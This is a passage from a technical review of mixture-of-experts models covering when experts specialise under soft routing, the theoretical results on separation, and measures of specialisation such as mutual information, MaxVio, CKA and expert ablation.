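The symmetric state is unstable if the gate can produce some $s$ and the experts some $\delta$ for which this average is not zero. The sign doesn't matter, because swapping the experts' roles reverses it. For the average to be nonzero, the leftover error must vary with something the gate can detect, in a way that the experts can correct.

Fitting $|x|$ with two straight lines passes this test. Both experts start from the flat line at 0.5, so $R = |x| - 0.5$. With $s$ equal to the sign of $x$ and $\delta = x$, the average is $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. If the experts could return only constants, the average would be zero, because the gate in this task can distinguish only the sign of $x$ and the leftover error averages to zero on each side of zero. A gate that could separate inputs near 0 from inputs near ±1 would make the symmetric state unstable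 even with constant experts.

The average is also zero if each expert already fits the whole target, like the two copies of $|x|$ described earlier, or if $R$ is random noise unrelated to the input.

Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, works through a case with many input dimensions. The inputs are Gaussian, and a flat boundary through the origin divides them in two. The target is a different function on each side, and the two functions differ by $c \cdot x$ for some fixed vector $c$. If the functions are $v \cdot x$ and $-v \cdot x$, where $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, the target is $|v \cdot x|$, the V shape again. The model has two linear experts and a softmax gate with linear scores.

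Rastegar assumes that the experts have already acquired a small contrast and asks what happens to a nearly balanced gate. The gate's parameters then grow along a direction correlated with $v$, as long as $c$ and $v$ are not orthogonal after accounting for the covariance of the inputs. Each gradient step multiplies them by $1 + \epsilon\lambda/\tau$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\lambda$ a positive constant of the problem, so halving the temperature doubles the growth per step. The argument depends on an assumption, which Rastegar does not derive, that a small tilt of the gate changes the error in a way that reinforces the experts' contrast. Rastegar presents the result as a local mechanism, not as a proof about joint training.

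The average of $R\,s\,\delta$ provides part of what is missing. This average is positive for the V-shaped target, so a gate tilt and a contrast between the experts reinforce each other. It is also positive when $c$ and $v$ are orthogonal, a case that Rastegar's condition leaves open. In that case, the gate has to follow $v$ while the experts' contrast follows $c$.

Xu and colleagues consider several groups, each with its own target and a fixed vector that represents it to the gate. The gate's scores are linear in that vector plus a bias, and every group starts with the same weights on the experts. The difference between two groups' weights then begins to change at a rate equal to the difference between their vectors, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the experts' outputs and errors. If the vectors are the same, or if the matrix maps their difference to zero, the gate cannot begin to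 give the two groups different weights.

For the two-group toy model, their formula gives a speed of $d/8$ times the squared distance between the vectors. The growth rate in the feedback loop with the experts is then $\sqrt{\eta}/4$ times the distance, so groups that are ten times closer take ten times as long to separate. Hidden-state collapse pushes token vectors towards one another, so it slows specialisation long before the groups become indistinguishable.

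If every input has the same target, the experts have nothing to divide. Xu and colleagues prove that a gate and experts with freely adjustable outputs then converge to a state in which the blend equals the target and every expert keeps some weight. For example, if two equally weighted experts start with outputs of 0.8 and 1.6 for a target of 1, the bound guarantees that neither weight ever falls below 0.148 at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the guaranteed minimum is only about 2 in 100 million, and Xu and colleagues show that slow experts can pass through a long stage in which the gate concentrates on a few of them. In this setting, a lopsided gate can therefore be a temporary effect of fast gate learning rather than a sign that the favoured expert has specialised.

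### A gate can lose its balance without dividing the work

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, leaves out the targets altogether. Each expert has a single score. Whenever the gate selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to the feedback strength $a$, and all scores decay at the rate $\gamma$. A softmax at temperature $\tau$ turns the scores into selection probabilities. Kiselev shows that equal scores are stable as long as

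$$a < N\gamma\tau.$$

Feedback above the threshold magnifies any small lead. With two experts and $\gamma = \tau = 1$, the threshold is $a = 2$. At $a = 3$, the scores settle about 2.6 apart, and one expert receives 93% of the inputs. Chance or a slight bias determines which expert receives the larger share.

Imbalance is also hard to reverse in this model. At $a = 4$, a gate that has settled on expert 1 stays there until the bias towards expert 2 exceeds about 1.07, although a gate without that history would favour expert 2 at a much smaller bias. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

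In Kiselev's model the scores do not depend on the input, so any loss of balance is routing concentration. Because it tracks only load, it cannot represent what happens in the two-group toy model, where the gate learns to send the groups to different experts while each expert receives half of the total weight throughout. The feedback in Kiselev's model is also constant, whereas in a trained mixture the gate's preference for an expert grows only if that expert's output reduces the error.

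Lowering the temperature makes the two-group toy model separate faster, and it also brings Kiselev's gate closer to collapse. A lower gate temperature therefore amplifies any contrast present, useful or not.

Kiselev also trained a small soft-routed mixture on a target that follows one sloping line for negative inputs and another for positive inputs, with a jump of 2 at zero and a slight ripple. Each of the two experts could fit only a straight line. When the gate had little built-in bias, the model learned to use both experts and switch between them near zero. With a strong bias towards one expert, the gate collapsed onto that expert and the error rose. The task suits soft routing because a single line leaves a large error and the gate can choose between experts from the sign of the input.

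### Too few examples can leave the experts unspecialised

The analyses so far concern how training proceeds. Kang and Oh (1996), in *Statistical Mechanics of the Mixture of Experts*, instead asked which solution is typical for a given amount of data. A "teacher" network with two experts labels inputs +1 or −1, and a "student" with the same architecture learns from these examples. Each expert applies its own linear rule, and a hard gate chooses between them according to which side of a plane the input lies on.

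The student's weights are drawn at random from a distribution in which configurations with more training errors are less likely, rather than learned by gradient descent. At the noise level that Kang and Oh plot, each additional error multiplies the probability by 0.82. They calculated the typical result in the limit of many input dimensions, using an approximation that is exact only at high noise.

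Below 51.5 examples per input dimension, the student's gate has no overlap with the teacher's, and each student expert resembles both teacher experts equally. The gate splits the inputs more or less at random, so each expert has to learn a mixture of two rules, and it cannot represent that mixture. Above the threshold, the gate's overlap rises steeply and each student expert comes to match a different teacher expert. With 100 input dimensions, the threshold is 5,150 examples for a model with about 300 weights.

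Below the threshold, the unspecialised solution is the typical one for that amount of data, so longer training would not help the student specialise, but more examples would. In the two-group toy, by contrast, the model is stuck on its way to a better solution. With four experts in a two-level tree, Kang and Oh found two thresholds. Above the first, the top gate learns its coarse split, while the experts within each branch still resemble each other. The lower gates need more examples to learn their finer splits.

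Kang and Oh found that the transition is continuous, which they regarded as an advantage because learning then has no poor local solution to get trapped in. The transition may not be continuous in larger mixtures. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) studied a related network, the committee machine, which adds up the outputs of its hidden units without a gate. It found a continuous transition with two hidden units but an abrupt one with three or more. In the abrupt case, the unspecialised solution remains a local minimum until the number of examples passes a further threshold. Kang and Oh analysed only two experts, and pairs of pairs in a tree, so their result does not show what happens with a single gate over many experts.

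The same type of transition appears in newer architectures. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) analyses a model with two attention heads, the parallel components a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, and finds a continuous transition at a critical amount of data. It also describes an unspecialised phase in which the heads are no longer interchangeable but neither has picked out the features hidden in the data, so breaking the symmetry is only the first step towards a useful division.

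*When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) points out that a mixture can predict well even when its experts are poorly learned, because errors in the experts' functions and in their weights can partly cancel where several active experts give similar predictions. Experts meant to do different things are easier to recover when their predictions clearly differ on the inputs they share.

### Proofs that experts do separate

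Much of the theory of mixtures does not cover training the experts and gate together. He et al., for example, bound the error of learning a gate but take as given how the experts train. Four analyses of joint training reach positive results, under quite different assumptions.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, prove that experts specialise under soft routing with a blended squared error. Their teacher has $m^*$ experts, each responding to one direction of the input, and a gate with one direction per expert. All these directions are mutually orthogonal. The student has the same form but more experts, about $m^* \log m^*$. The inputs are high-dimensional and Gaussian, and the loss is an average over unlimited data.

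The proof tracks the alignment between student and teacher directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and typically about 0.03 for two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Early in training, a student expert's alignment with a teacher expert grows at a rate proportional to the square of that alignment, so small leads widen. If two student experts start with alignments of 0.03 and 0.02 with the same teacher expert, the second has reached only 0.054 by the time the first reaches 0.5. The first then removes most of the error that was driving the second one's growth.

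The gate's alignment grows in proportion to the cube of the expert's alignment, so the gate follows once its expert has begun to specialise. The pairs align with their teacher counterparts one after another, and each teacher expert ends up matched by exactly one student expert. A simulation with 5 teacher experts and 25 student experts in 1,000 dimensions showed this one-to-one matching. The unneeded student experts stay nearly orthogonal to everything, and Liao and Kyrillidis prove that a simple procedure can prune them. Further training of the pruned model converges to zero error.

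An important reason compromise fails here is that the experts are cubic. Consider a student direction equally aligned with five teacher directions, with an alignment of 0.447 to each. For cubic experts, the correlation with the target is the sum of the cubed alignments, which is 0.447 for this compromise and 1 for an exact match to one teacher. (This leaves out the part of the gate that varies with the input.) For linear experts, the alignments are summed without cubing, so the compromise gives 2.24 and the exact match still gives 1. Training therefore moves linear experts toward the average first, but moves cubic experts toward a single teacher.

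Two other choices help. The student's weight vectors have a fixed length, so one expert cannot double its output while another cancels the excess. Each gate weight is a separate sigmoid between 0 and 1, and the weights do not have to sum to one, so raising one expert's weight does not lower the others. The theorem does not cover a softmax gate.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) studies data that fall into clusters. Each cluster has its own nonlinear function, and all clusters share another function whose coefficient is positive in some clusters and negative in others. The coefficients add up to zero, so the shared function cancels in the average over all the data, just as the targets +1 and −1 do in the two-group toy example. The paper proves that an ordinary neural network fails to detect this structure and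 that a mixture of experts detects it.

The mixture trains in four stages. First, the experts train with the gate's parameters still at zero, until random differences in their starting weights lead some neurons to learn the functions of particular clusters. Next, the gate takes a single training step, which aligns it with the clusters. The experts then restart from new random weights and train with the updated gate, and finally their output layers are fitted separately. The first two stages use top-1 routing weighted by the softmax probability, and the later ones use every expert whose score is above zero. The result shows that experts can start to differ before the gate guides them, but it does not show that ordinary joint training with soft routing would reach the same division.

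An older result explains why theorists separate the stages. Makkuva, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the gridlock in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard method for fitting the gate and experts together, often got stuck in poor solutions. EM alternates between computing each expert's responsibility for every example and refitting the model with those responsibilities. It is comparatively easy to find the experts when the gate is known, or the gate when the experts are known, but at the start neither is known.

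Makkuva and colleagues avoided the deadlock by first estimating the experts without the gate, using specially constructed averages of products of inputs and outputs. They then ran EM for the gate alone and proved that it converges from a random start. The method assumes Gaussian inputs and a known activation function. Their result shows that the data can contain enough information to identify the experts even when joint training fails to find them.

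Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, return to training the gate and experts together. They assume the inputs come from $m$ Gaussian clusters and the output in each cluster is a linear function plus noise, which leads to a softmax gate over linear experts. They prove that a gradient version of EM reaches any accuracy down to a very small limit in a polynomial number of steps, with about $m \log m$ experts when the clusters are equally common. The proof requires the clusters to be far apart and each expert to start from a least-squares fit to the data around its own gate centre.

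Spare experts are necessary because the gate centres start at randomly chosen data points, and each cluster should get at least one. With six equally common clusters, six random centres cover all of them only 1.5% of the time, and full coverage takes 14.7 centres on average. In experiments with up to 50 clusters, the chance of success rose sharply when the number of experts was around $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of clusters, and stayed low when there were only as many experts as clusters.

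Candocia and colleagues also found that two of their assumptions were stricter than necessary. Randomly initialised experts succeeded almost as often as those that started from the least-squares fit, and many runs succeeded with clusters much closer together than the proof requires. A more important departure from common practice is their training objective, which measures how probable both the inputs and the outputs are under the model. This lets the gate learn where the clusters lie directly from the inputs. Under a blended loss, the gate learns only through its effect on the error, and it has no such effect in the symmetric state.

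The same experiments cast doubt on even use of experts as a sign that a model is working well. Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to six clusters and measured the effective number of experts in use, which equals 6 if six experts share the load evenly. Without a balancing penalty, this number was 6.09 for equally common clusters, where the ideal was 6, and 3.82 for unequal clusters, where the ideal was 3.79. Penalties that pushed the gate towards uniform use raised these numbers, but once the coefficient reached 0.4, the success rate fell from 100% for equal clusters and 85% for unequal clusters to between 25% and 45%. It fell even for equally common clusters because the penalty spread the load over all 16 experts instead of the six needed.

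### Which conditions favour separation

| Analysis | Gate | Order of learning | Objective | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and Kyrillidis | Separate sigmoids | Together, with the experts leading | Blended squared error | Orthogonal teacher, cubic experts, fixed-length weights |
| Kawata and colleagues | Top-1, then a threshold | Experts, gate, experts again | Several, by stage | Distinct clusters, staged training |
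| Makkuva and colleagues | Softmax | Experts, then gate | Averages of the data, then likelihood | Gaussian inputs, known activation |
| Candocia and colleagues | Softmax | Together | Likelihood of inputs and outputs | Distant clusters, least-squares start |

None of the four covers the usual soft-routed design, in which a softmax gate and randomly initialised experts train together on the blended error. The two-group calculation covers it, but only for two constants. It shows that instability arises easily, because almost any difference grows if the compromise leaves a suitable error. The details determine what the growth leads to and whether it finishes before training stops.

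Small or simple experts favour specialisation, provided each can still learn one part of the task. If a single expert can fit the whole task, dividing the task cannot reduce the error. Adding experts also favours specialisation, because it becomes more likely that one starts near each part. The cubic experts of Liao and Kyrillidis have both advantages, since one expert cannot cover two teacher directions and there are more experts than directions.

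For experts to separate, the gate needs inputs that show which part of the task an example belongs to. It should also learn faster than the experts, so that the experts do not settle into cancelling each other's errors. Training also needs enough examples, because the typical solution below Kang and Oh's threshold is unspecialised.

These conditions are harder to meet in a deep network than in the theory. In the proofs, the gate receives a fixed representation of each input that already contains the clusters or directions. In a deep network, the lower layers learn that representation at the same time as the experts learn. If those layers represent two parts of the task with nearly the same vector, the gate separates the two parts slowly or not at all.

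## How can one tell whether experts have specialised?

Specialisation depends on both the gate and the experts, but most published measures cover only one of them. Measuring the gate takes little work because the model already computes the gate's weights. Measuring the experts takes more, because it requires running them on the same inputs or altering the model and seeing what it then does worse.

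### Measures of the gate

Suppose a model has four experts and sorts its inputs into four equally common classes, A to D. The table gives the weights on experts 1 to 4 under two possible gates.

| | Uniform gate | One-to-one gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Class B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Class C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
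| Class D | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Average load | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Entropy per input | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy of average use | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The average load is identical, although the uniform gate ignores the input and the one-to-one gate divides the classes perfectly. (A softmax gate can only approach the one-to-one column. With 0.97 on the favoured expert and 0.01 on each of the others, the mutual information is 1.76 bits.)

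Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how evenly a set of weights is spread. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* computes it in two ways over $n$ inputs:

$$H_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x H(p(x)), \qquad H_u = H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x p(x)\Big), \qquad I(E;X) = H_u - H_s.$$

$H_s$ is the entropy per input and $H_u$ is the entropy of average use. The difference $H_u - H_s$ is the mutual information between expert and input. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about which expert the gate would pick if its weights were probabilities. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) calls $H_u$ utilisation and $H_s$ ambiguity. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses another kind of entropy to prove a similar result, that when average use is perfectly balanced, a gate that weights the experts equally for every token carries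 no information about the token.

Neither entropy alone shows whether experts have specialised. A gate that sends every input to expert 1 has zero entropy per input, but the entropy of its average use is also zero, so the mutual information between input and expert is zero.

Papers even disagree about whether low per-input entropy is good or bad. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (Hussamuddin and Fayyaz, 2026) treats a per-input entropy of zero as total collapse, which would make the one-to-one gate a collapsed one. The paper trained a soft-routed model with seven experts to recognise four emotions from text, speech and motion capture. The model did rely too heavily on a few experts, but this showed in how often each expert was the top choice. In the worst run, two experts were the top choice for 99.1% of test samples and three were the top choice for none. When the three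 kinds of input exchanged information before the gate, the effective number of experts per input rose from 1.88 to 3.25, and different emotions went to different experts. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, far less than the variation between runs.

*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the percentage of experts in effective use both locally (per input) and globally (on average). The uniform gate scores 100% on both measures, the one-to-one gate scores 0% locally and 100% globally, and the gate that always picks expert 1 scores 0% on both.

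A gate can have a high $I(E;X)$ even when it divides the inputs by something irrelevant. For example, it could split images sharply by brightness and score 2 bits even if brightness is unrelated to class. The alternative is to measure the mutual information between expert and class, $I(E;Y) = H(E) + H(Y) - H(E,Y)$, from a table of how often the gate selects each expert for each class. The brightness gate would then score 0. However, $I(E;Y)$ can also be low when experts divide the work sensibly in ways that don't match the labels.

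With synthetic data, the right division of inputs among experts can be known in advance. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) generates each input from one of $R$ known rules and gives the model $R$ modules. Its alignment score is the distance from the gate's table to the nearest one-to-one table. Its adaptation score measures whether the loads follow changes in how common each rule is. If class A in the example grows to 70% of the inputs and the others shrink to 10% each, the one-to-one gate's loads become 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, while the uniform gate's loads stay at 25% each. Average loads can therefore reveal a gate that ignores its input, but only when the mix of inputs changes.

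Language models have no known rules, so *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares loads across subject areas such as law and medicine. Its domain isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one area's loads and those of the others. If the four classes were subject areas, the uniform gate would score 0 and the one-to-one gate would score 1.

None of these numbers depends on what the experts compute. Four identical experts behind a one-to-one gate would still score 2 bits. Higher mutual information also need not reduce error. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* trained mixtures of 20 experts on CIFAR-100 and, in some runs, added a penalty for unequal use of the experts. With the penalty, the mutual information between expert and class rose from 0.97 to 4.18 bits, close to the maximum of 4.32, but test error also rose, from 46.0% to 48.3%.

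### Balanced loads can hide interchangeable experts

Developers of sparse language models usually watch the load. A common statistic is MaxVio, the excess of the busiest expert over the average, as a fraction of the average. If expert $i$ receives $c_i$ tokens and the mean over all experts is $\bar c$, then

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i c_i}{\bar c} - 1.$$

Based on experiments with models of about 50 billion parameters, Li, Jin and colleagues warn that this number can stay near zero while the experts develop no meaningful functional differences. Every expert gets its fair share of tokens, but several respond to similar tokens and contribute little to the output. Their parameters may still look different because of random initialisation.

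Li and colleagues studied the router of a model with 512 experts, of which 8 process each token. They measured the top-k margin, the gap between the raw scores of the strongest expert and the weakest of the selected eight. A small margin means that the router scores its chosen experts barely higher than the next candidates. They report that early layers are more prone to silent under-specialisation, and later layers to routing concentration. However, the margin describes only the router's scores, and two experts with tied scores could still compute different things. It can identify layers to examine, but it does not show that the experts there are redundant.

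Li and colleagues also compute MaxVio from the total weight each expert receives instead of the token count. Soft routing needs this version because every expert processes every input, so the counts are always equal. Two experts with constant weights of 0.95 and 0.05 have a count-based MaxVio of 0 and a weight-based one of 0.9. For the uniform gate, both versions are 0.

The same experiments also tested z-loss, a penalty on large router scores (usually the squared logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores). Its inventors meant it to keep training numerically stable, but Li and colleagues argue that practitioners have mistaken it for a load-balancing tool. At large coefficients it caused severe routing concentration in the last layer, yet it reduced under-specialisation in the first layers. A load statistic averaged over the layers could miss both effects.

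### Comparing outputs on the same inputs

One can test whether experts compute different functions by bypassing the gate, running every expert on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between two output vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. However, an offset shared by all experts pushes the cosine towards 1 even if they respond to the input in opposite ways, and *Meta Expert* (2026) notes that plain cosines shrink towards zero in high dimensions.

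Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to neural networks, compares patterns across many inputs instead. Let $X_i$ hold the outputs of expert $i$, with one row per input and one column per feature, and let $\tilde X_i$ be the same matrix after subtracting each column's mean. Then, in the linear form that *ITC-MoE* (2026) uses for experts,

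$$\text{CKA}(X_i, X_j) = \frac{\lVert \tilde X_i^\top \tilde X_j \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X_i^\top \tilde X_i \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde X_j^\top \tilde X_j \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences of scale and rotation.

In *Function Over Form*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the square root of CKA to compare 128 experts trained under several routing methods. The method with the most balanced loads had the most similar experts, with a mean of 0.263 in the fourth layer, compared with 0.084 to 0.089 for the three other methods. This direct measurement of the experts supports the warning about balanced loads. A method that penalises similar routing vectors had the least similar experts in that layer, but it also had the worst perplexity of the six methods tested. He, Liu and colleagues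 attribute this to its skewed loads, which left some experts barely used.

CKA also varies with factors unrelated to specialisation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard formula inflates similarity when there are few samples relative to the number of features. For two sets of unrelated Gaussian features, each with $p$ dimensions measured on $n$ inputs, the score is about $p/(n+p)$. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.43 on 1,000 tokens and 0.07 on 10,000, so CKA scores are hard to interpret if a study omits the sample size or doesn't use the corrected formula. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations.

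Some evidence suggests that one expert can replace another when the CKA between them is high. *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers* (2026) overwrote experts in deep layers of a sparse language model with experts from shallow layers. Perplexity rose moderately when the replacements were chosen by CKA and sharply when they were chosen at random.

### Orthogonal weights do not make outputs orthogonal

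Comparing experts' weights gives little information about their function, though it is easier than running the experts. Reordering an expert's hidden units rearranges its weight matrix but leaves its output unchanged, so two experts can compute the same thing with weights that look unrelated.

*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) measured both kinds of similarity in models with about 130 million parameters and 8 experts per layer, 2 of them active per token. Weight overlap was the squared cosine between two experts' flattened weight matrices, averaged over all pairs of experts. Activation overlap was the average squared cosine between the outputs of the two active experts. Without any regularisation penalty, weight overlap was 0.0005 and activation overlap was 0.57. The weights were therefore nearly orthogonal, while the outputs had a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.76.

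Kim then trained with seven strengths of a penalty on weight overlap, including zero, and found no significant correlation between the two measures (r = −0.293, p = 0.523). This result is weak evidence on its own, because seven points leave a 95% confidence interval from −0.857 to 0.590. The penalty also failed to reduce weight overlap, which rose to 0.0028 at the highest strength, so the study never produced weights more orthogonal than the baseline's. The large gap between 0.0005 and 0.57 is stronger evidence.

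The gap has a simple algebraic source. Flattened weight matrices are orthogonal when the trace of $W_1^\top W_2$ is zero, which constrains one sum and leaves the rest of the product free. Take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two experts' matrices can be orthogonal when flattened into vectors, yet both map the input (1, 0) to (1, 0). If most inputs lie near that direction, the two experts are duplicates in practice. Kim also suspects that the nonlinear steps inside each expert contribute to the similarity, since they can bring different activations closer together, but did not isolate their effect.

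### Removing, swapping and isolating experts

Interventions measure how the experts affect the model's predictions. One can remove an expert by setting its weight to zero, usually rescaling the other weights, and then record the change in loss. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this in OLMoE, a sparse language model with 8 active experts per token. In the layers it tested up to layer 9, removing the 7 highest-weighted active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In layer 15, removing 2 raised it by 0.155 nats, and removing 7 raised it by 0.431.

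Removing an expert may have little effect for more than one reason. If two experts are copies, removing either does no harm but removing both does. If the whole layer contributes little, removing every expert is harmless. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found this second case in the lower layers of models with 768 experts, where loads and losses looked normal but masking all the routed experts barely affected quality. The experts' weights had shrunk to less than a tenth of their initial size. Changing the optimiser's settings kept the weights large, but performance on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly, so a normal weight size doesn't prove that an expert is useful. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also points out that removing whole experts doesn't reveal redundancy inside an expert, where nearly 40% of the channels may carry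 negligible information.

One way to test whether experts have specialised is to swap them and measure how much the result changes. *UniPool* (2026) randomised the routing within single deep layers of production models and found that the learned choice of experts added little over a random one. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one selected expert with one that the gate had ranked too low to select. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. Some of that similarity is expected even if the experts have specialised, because lower-ranked experts have smaller weights and the other selected experts stay in place. A stricter test would measure the change in loss and give the substitute the same weight as the expert it replaces.

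The last procedure isolates an expert by giving it a weight of 1 and every other expert 0. Each expert should be tested on the inputs where the gate gives it the most weight, because scoring every expert on the full test set would favour generalists. In the earlier toy task, where two straight lines have to fit $|x|$, the specialist $x$ has a mean squared error of 0.667 over the whole range, compared with 0.083 for the flat line at 0.5.

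For the same toy, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Specialised (x and −x) | Under-specialised (both 0.5) | Co-adapted (2x and −2x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information, expert and sign of x | 0.92 bits | 0 to almost 1 bit, depending on the gate | 0.19 bits |
| Cosine between outputs | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| CKA | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Blended loss | 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Blended loss without expert 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 1.667 |
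| Loss of the favoured expert alone, on its own inputs | 0 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

CKA does badly because, for experts with a single output, it equals the squared correlation, which is 1 for any pair of opposite lines. Centring also reduces constant outputs to zero. The cosine separates the under-specialised pair from the specialised and co-adapted pairs but gives those two the same score.

Removing an expert helps distinguish under-specialisation from co-adaptation, because dropping one of two identical experts changes nothing, while dropping half of a cancelling pair greatly increases the error. Removal also harms a specialised pair, but without expert 2 the specialised model fails only on negative inputs, which expert 2 handled. The co-adapted model also gets worse on positive inputs, where expert 1 was supposed to be the specialist. Evaluating each expert alone shows co-adaptation directly,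 since the favoured expert has an error of 0.333 on inputs that the blend predicts perfectly.

The competitive loss minus the blended loss, which is the spread term of the earlier identity, summarises isolation in one number. It is 0.013 for the specialised pair, 0 for the under-specialised one and 1 for the co-adapted one. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* uses the same difference to define diversity for classifiers too. That paper's bias-subtraction check doesn't work for a mixture, because a gate changes the weights from input to input, so the biases no longer cancel.

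Testing an expert in isolation gives results that are harder to interpret inside a deep network, because later layers have been trained only on blends of expert outputs. A single expert at full weight may fail because its output differs from those blends, even if it has learned something useful. A milder test keeps a few experts instead of one, and *Beyond Parameter Count* uses a subset test of this kind on Soft MoE.

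## What do experiments show when expert outputs or parameters are averaged?

Experimenters rarely run the experts one at a time. Most train a mixture, look at which expert the gate favours for each kind of input, and compare the whole model with a single network. A few use tasks whose correct division they know in advance, so they can measure how much worse a learned division performs than the correct one.

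### Tasks with a known division

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* tests mixtures on tasks made of 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random inputs and a label that names the rule, and the target is a weighted sum of the inputs, with different weights for each rule. Other versions replace the sum with an attention operation or with a process that unfolds over time. The mixtures have one expert per rule and a dense gate, and the loss is computed on their blended output.

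The study trained about 20,000 models of four kinds: a single network, a mixture whose gate received the whole example, a mixture whose gate received only the rule label, and a mixture with no learned gate, in which the label selected a separate expert for each rule. The mixture with no learned gate did best in most comparisons, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. The mixture whose gate received the whole example usually beat the single network, but often by a small margin, and with few rules the single network did about as well or better.

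Both learned gates concentrated routing, leaving some experts underused while others covered several rules. Experts also matched rules less well as the number of rules grew, so the models under-specialised too. Hiding the two inputs from the gate helped only slightly.

A more likely explanation than a shortage of examples is that each expert received the rule label as well as the inputs, so one expert could learn several rules alone and leave the others little error to learn from, as in the DenseNet ensembles. Every training step used new data, which rules out a shortage. The conclusion is limited because the study did not tune settings such as the learning rate. The given division also made the gate hard, so its advantage may come partly from using one expert at a time.

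*Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* ran a similar test on real images, again with a dense gate and a blended output. When five experts were trained on the ten handwritten digits, the gate used only three of the experts. When six experts were trained on six clothing classes and six digit classes, one expert handled both clothing and digits.

The experimenters trained two gates to find out whether a better division existed. One learned alongside untrained experts, as usual. The other learned to choose among five experts that had each already trained on two digits, such as 0 and 7. They then froze each gate and trained a new set of experts behind it.

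| Gate learned alongside | Digits: test error | Digits: training loss | Clothing and digits: test error | Clothing and digits: training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained experts | 12% | 0.19 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Experts trained on two classes each | 8% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.13 |

The usual gate's division was worse even on the training data, so joint training had reached a poor solution when the same architecture could represent a better one. Part of the gain probably comes from the gate, because a gate that recognises which pair a digit belongs to has already narrowed ten classes to two. This gate was also much larger than the experts: based on the layer sizes, it had about 26,000 parameters and each expert had about 1,400.

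### Merged experts share one correction

Averaging parameters instead of outputs leaves the division of labour just as open. If the merged network has parameters $\bar\theta = \sum_i p_i \theta_i$ and the loss is $L$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar\theta}.$$

When expert parameters are averaged, each expert's gradient on an input is the merged network's gradient scaled by that expert's weight, regardless of what the expert would have output alone. In the toy task of fitting $|x|$ with two straight lines, merging the lines gives the same answer as blending their outputs, so the co-adapted pair $2x$ and $-2x$ is still a perfect solution.

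When parameters are averaged, as when outputs are, experts that start out identical become usefully different only if the gate's weights vary from input to input. If the weights are constant, the experts' gradients are multiples of one another. Optimisers of the Adam family largely cancel even this difference in scale, because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradient.

### Merging in pretrained models

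Muqeeth and colleagues tested SMEAR, their merging method, by inserting small trainable experts into pretrained models and freezing nearly all the original weights. They trained T5, a language model, on eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with 8 experts at each of 60 points in the network. They trained ResNet-18, an image model, to recognise 345 kinds of object in DomainNet, which contains six styles of picture, including photographs, paintings and sketches. This model had 6 experts at each of 8 points. The gate was dense and produced one set of mixing weights for each input.

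The table gives average scores over five runs. The language average covers 11 scores, because some datasets have two. The third column leaves out CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Model | Language | Language without CoLA | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output averaging | 81.7 | 86.5 | 62.9 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 86.4 | 62.0 |
| One large expert, same total parameters | 80.2 | 86.2 | 60.8 |
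| One small expert | 78.4 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Expert fixed by dataset or picture style | 78.5 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
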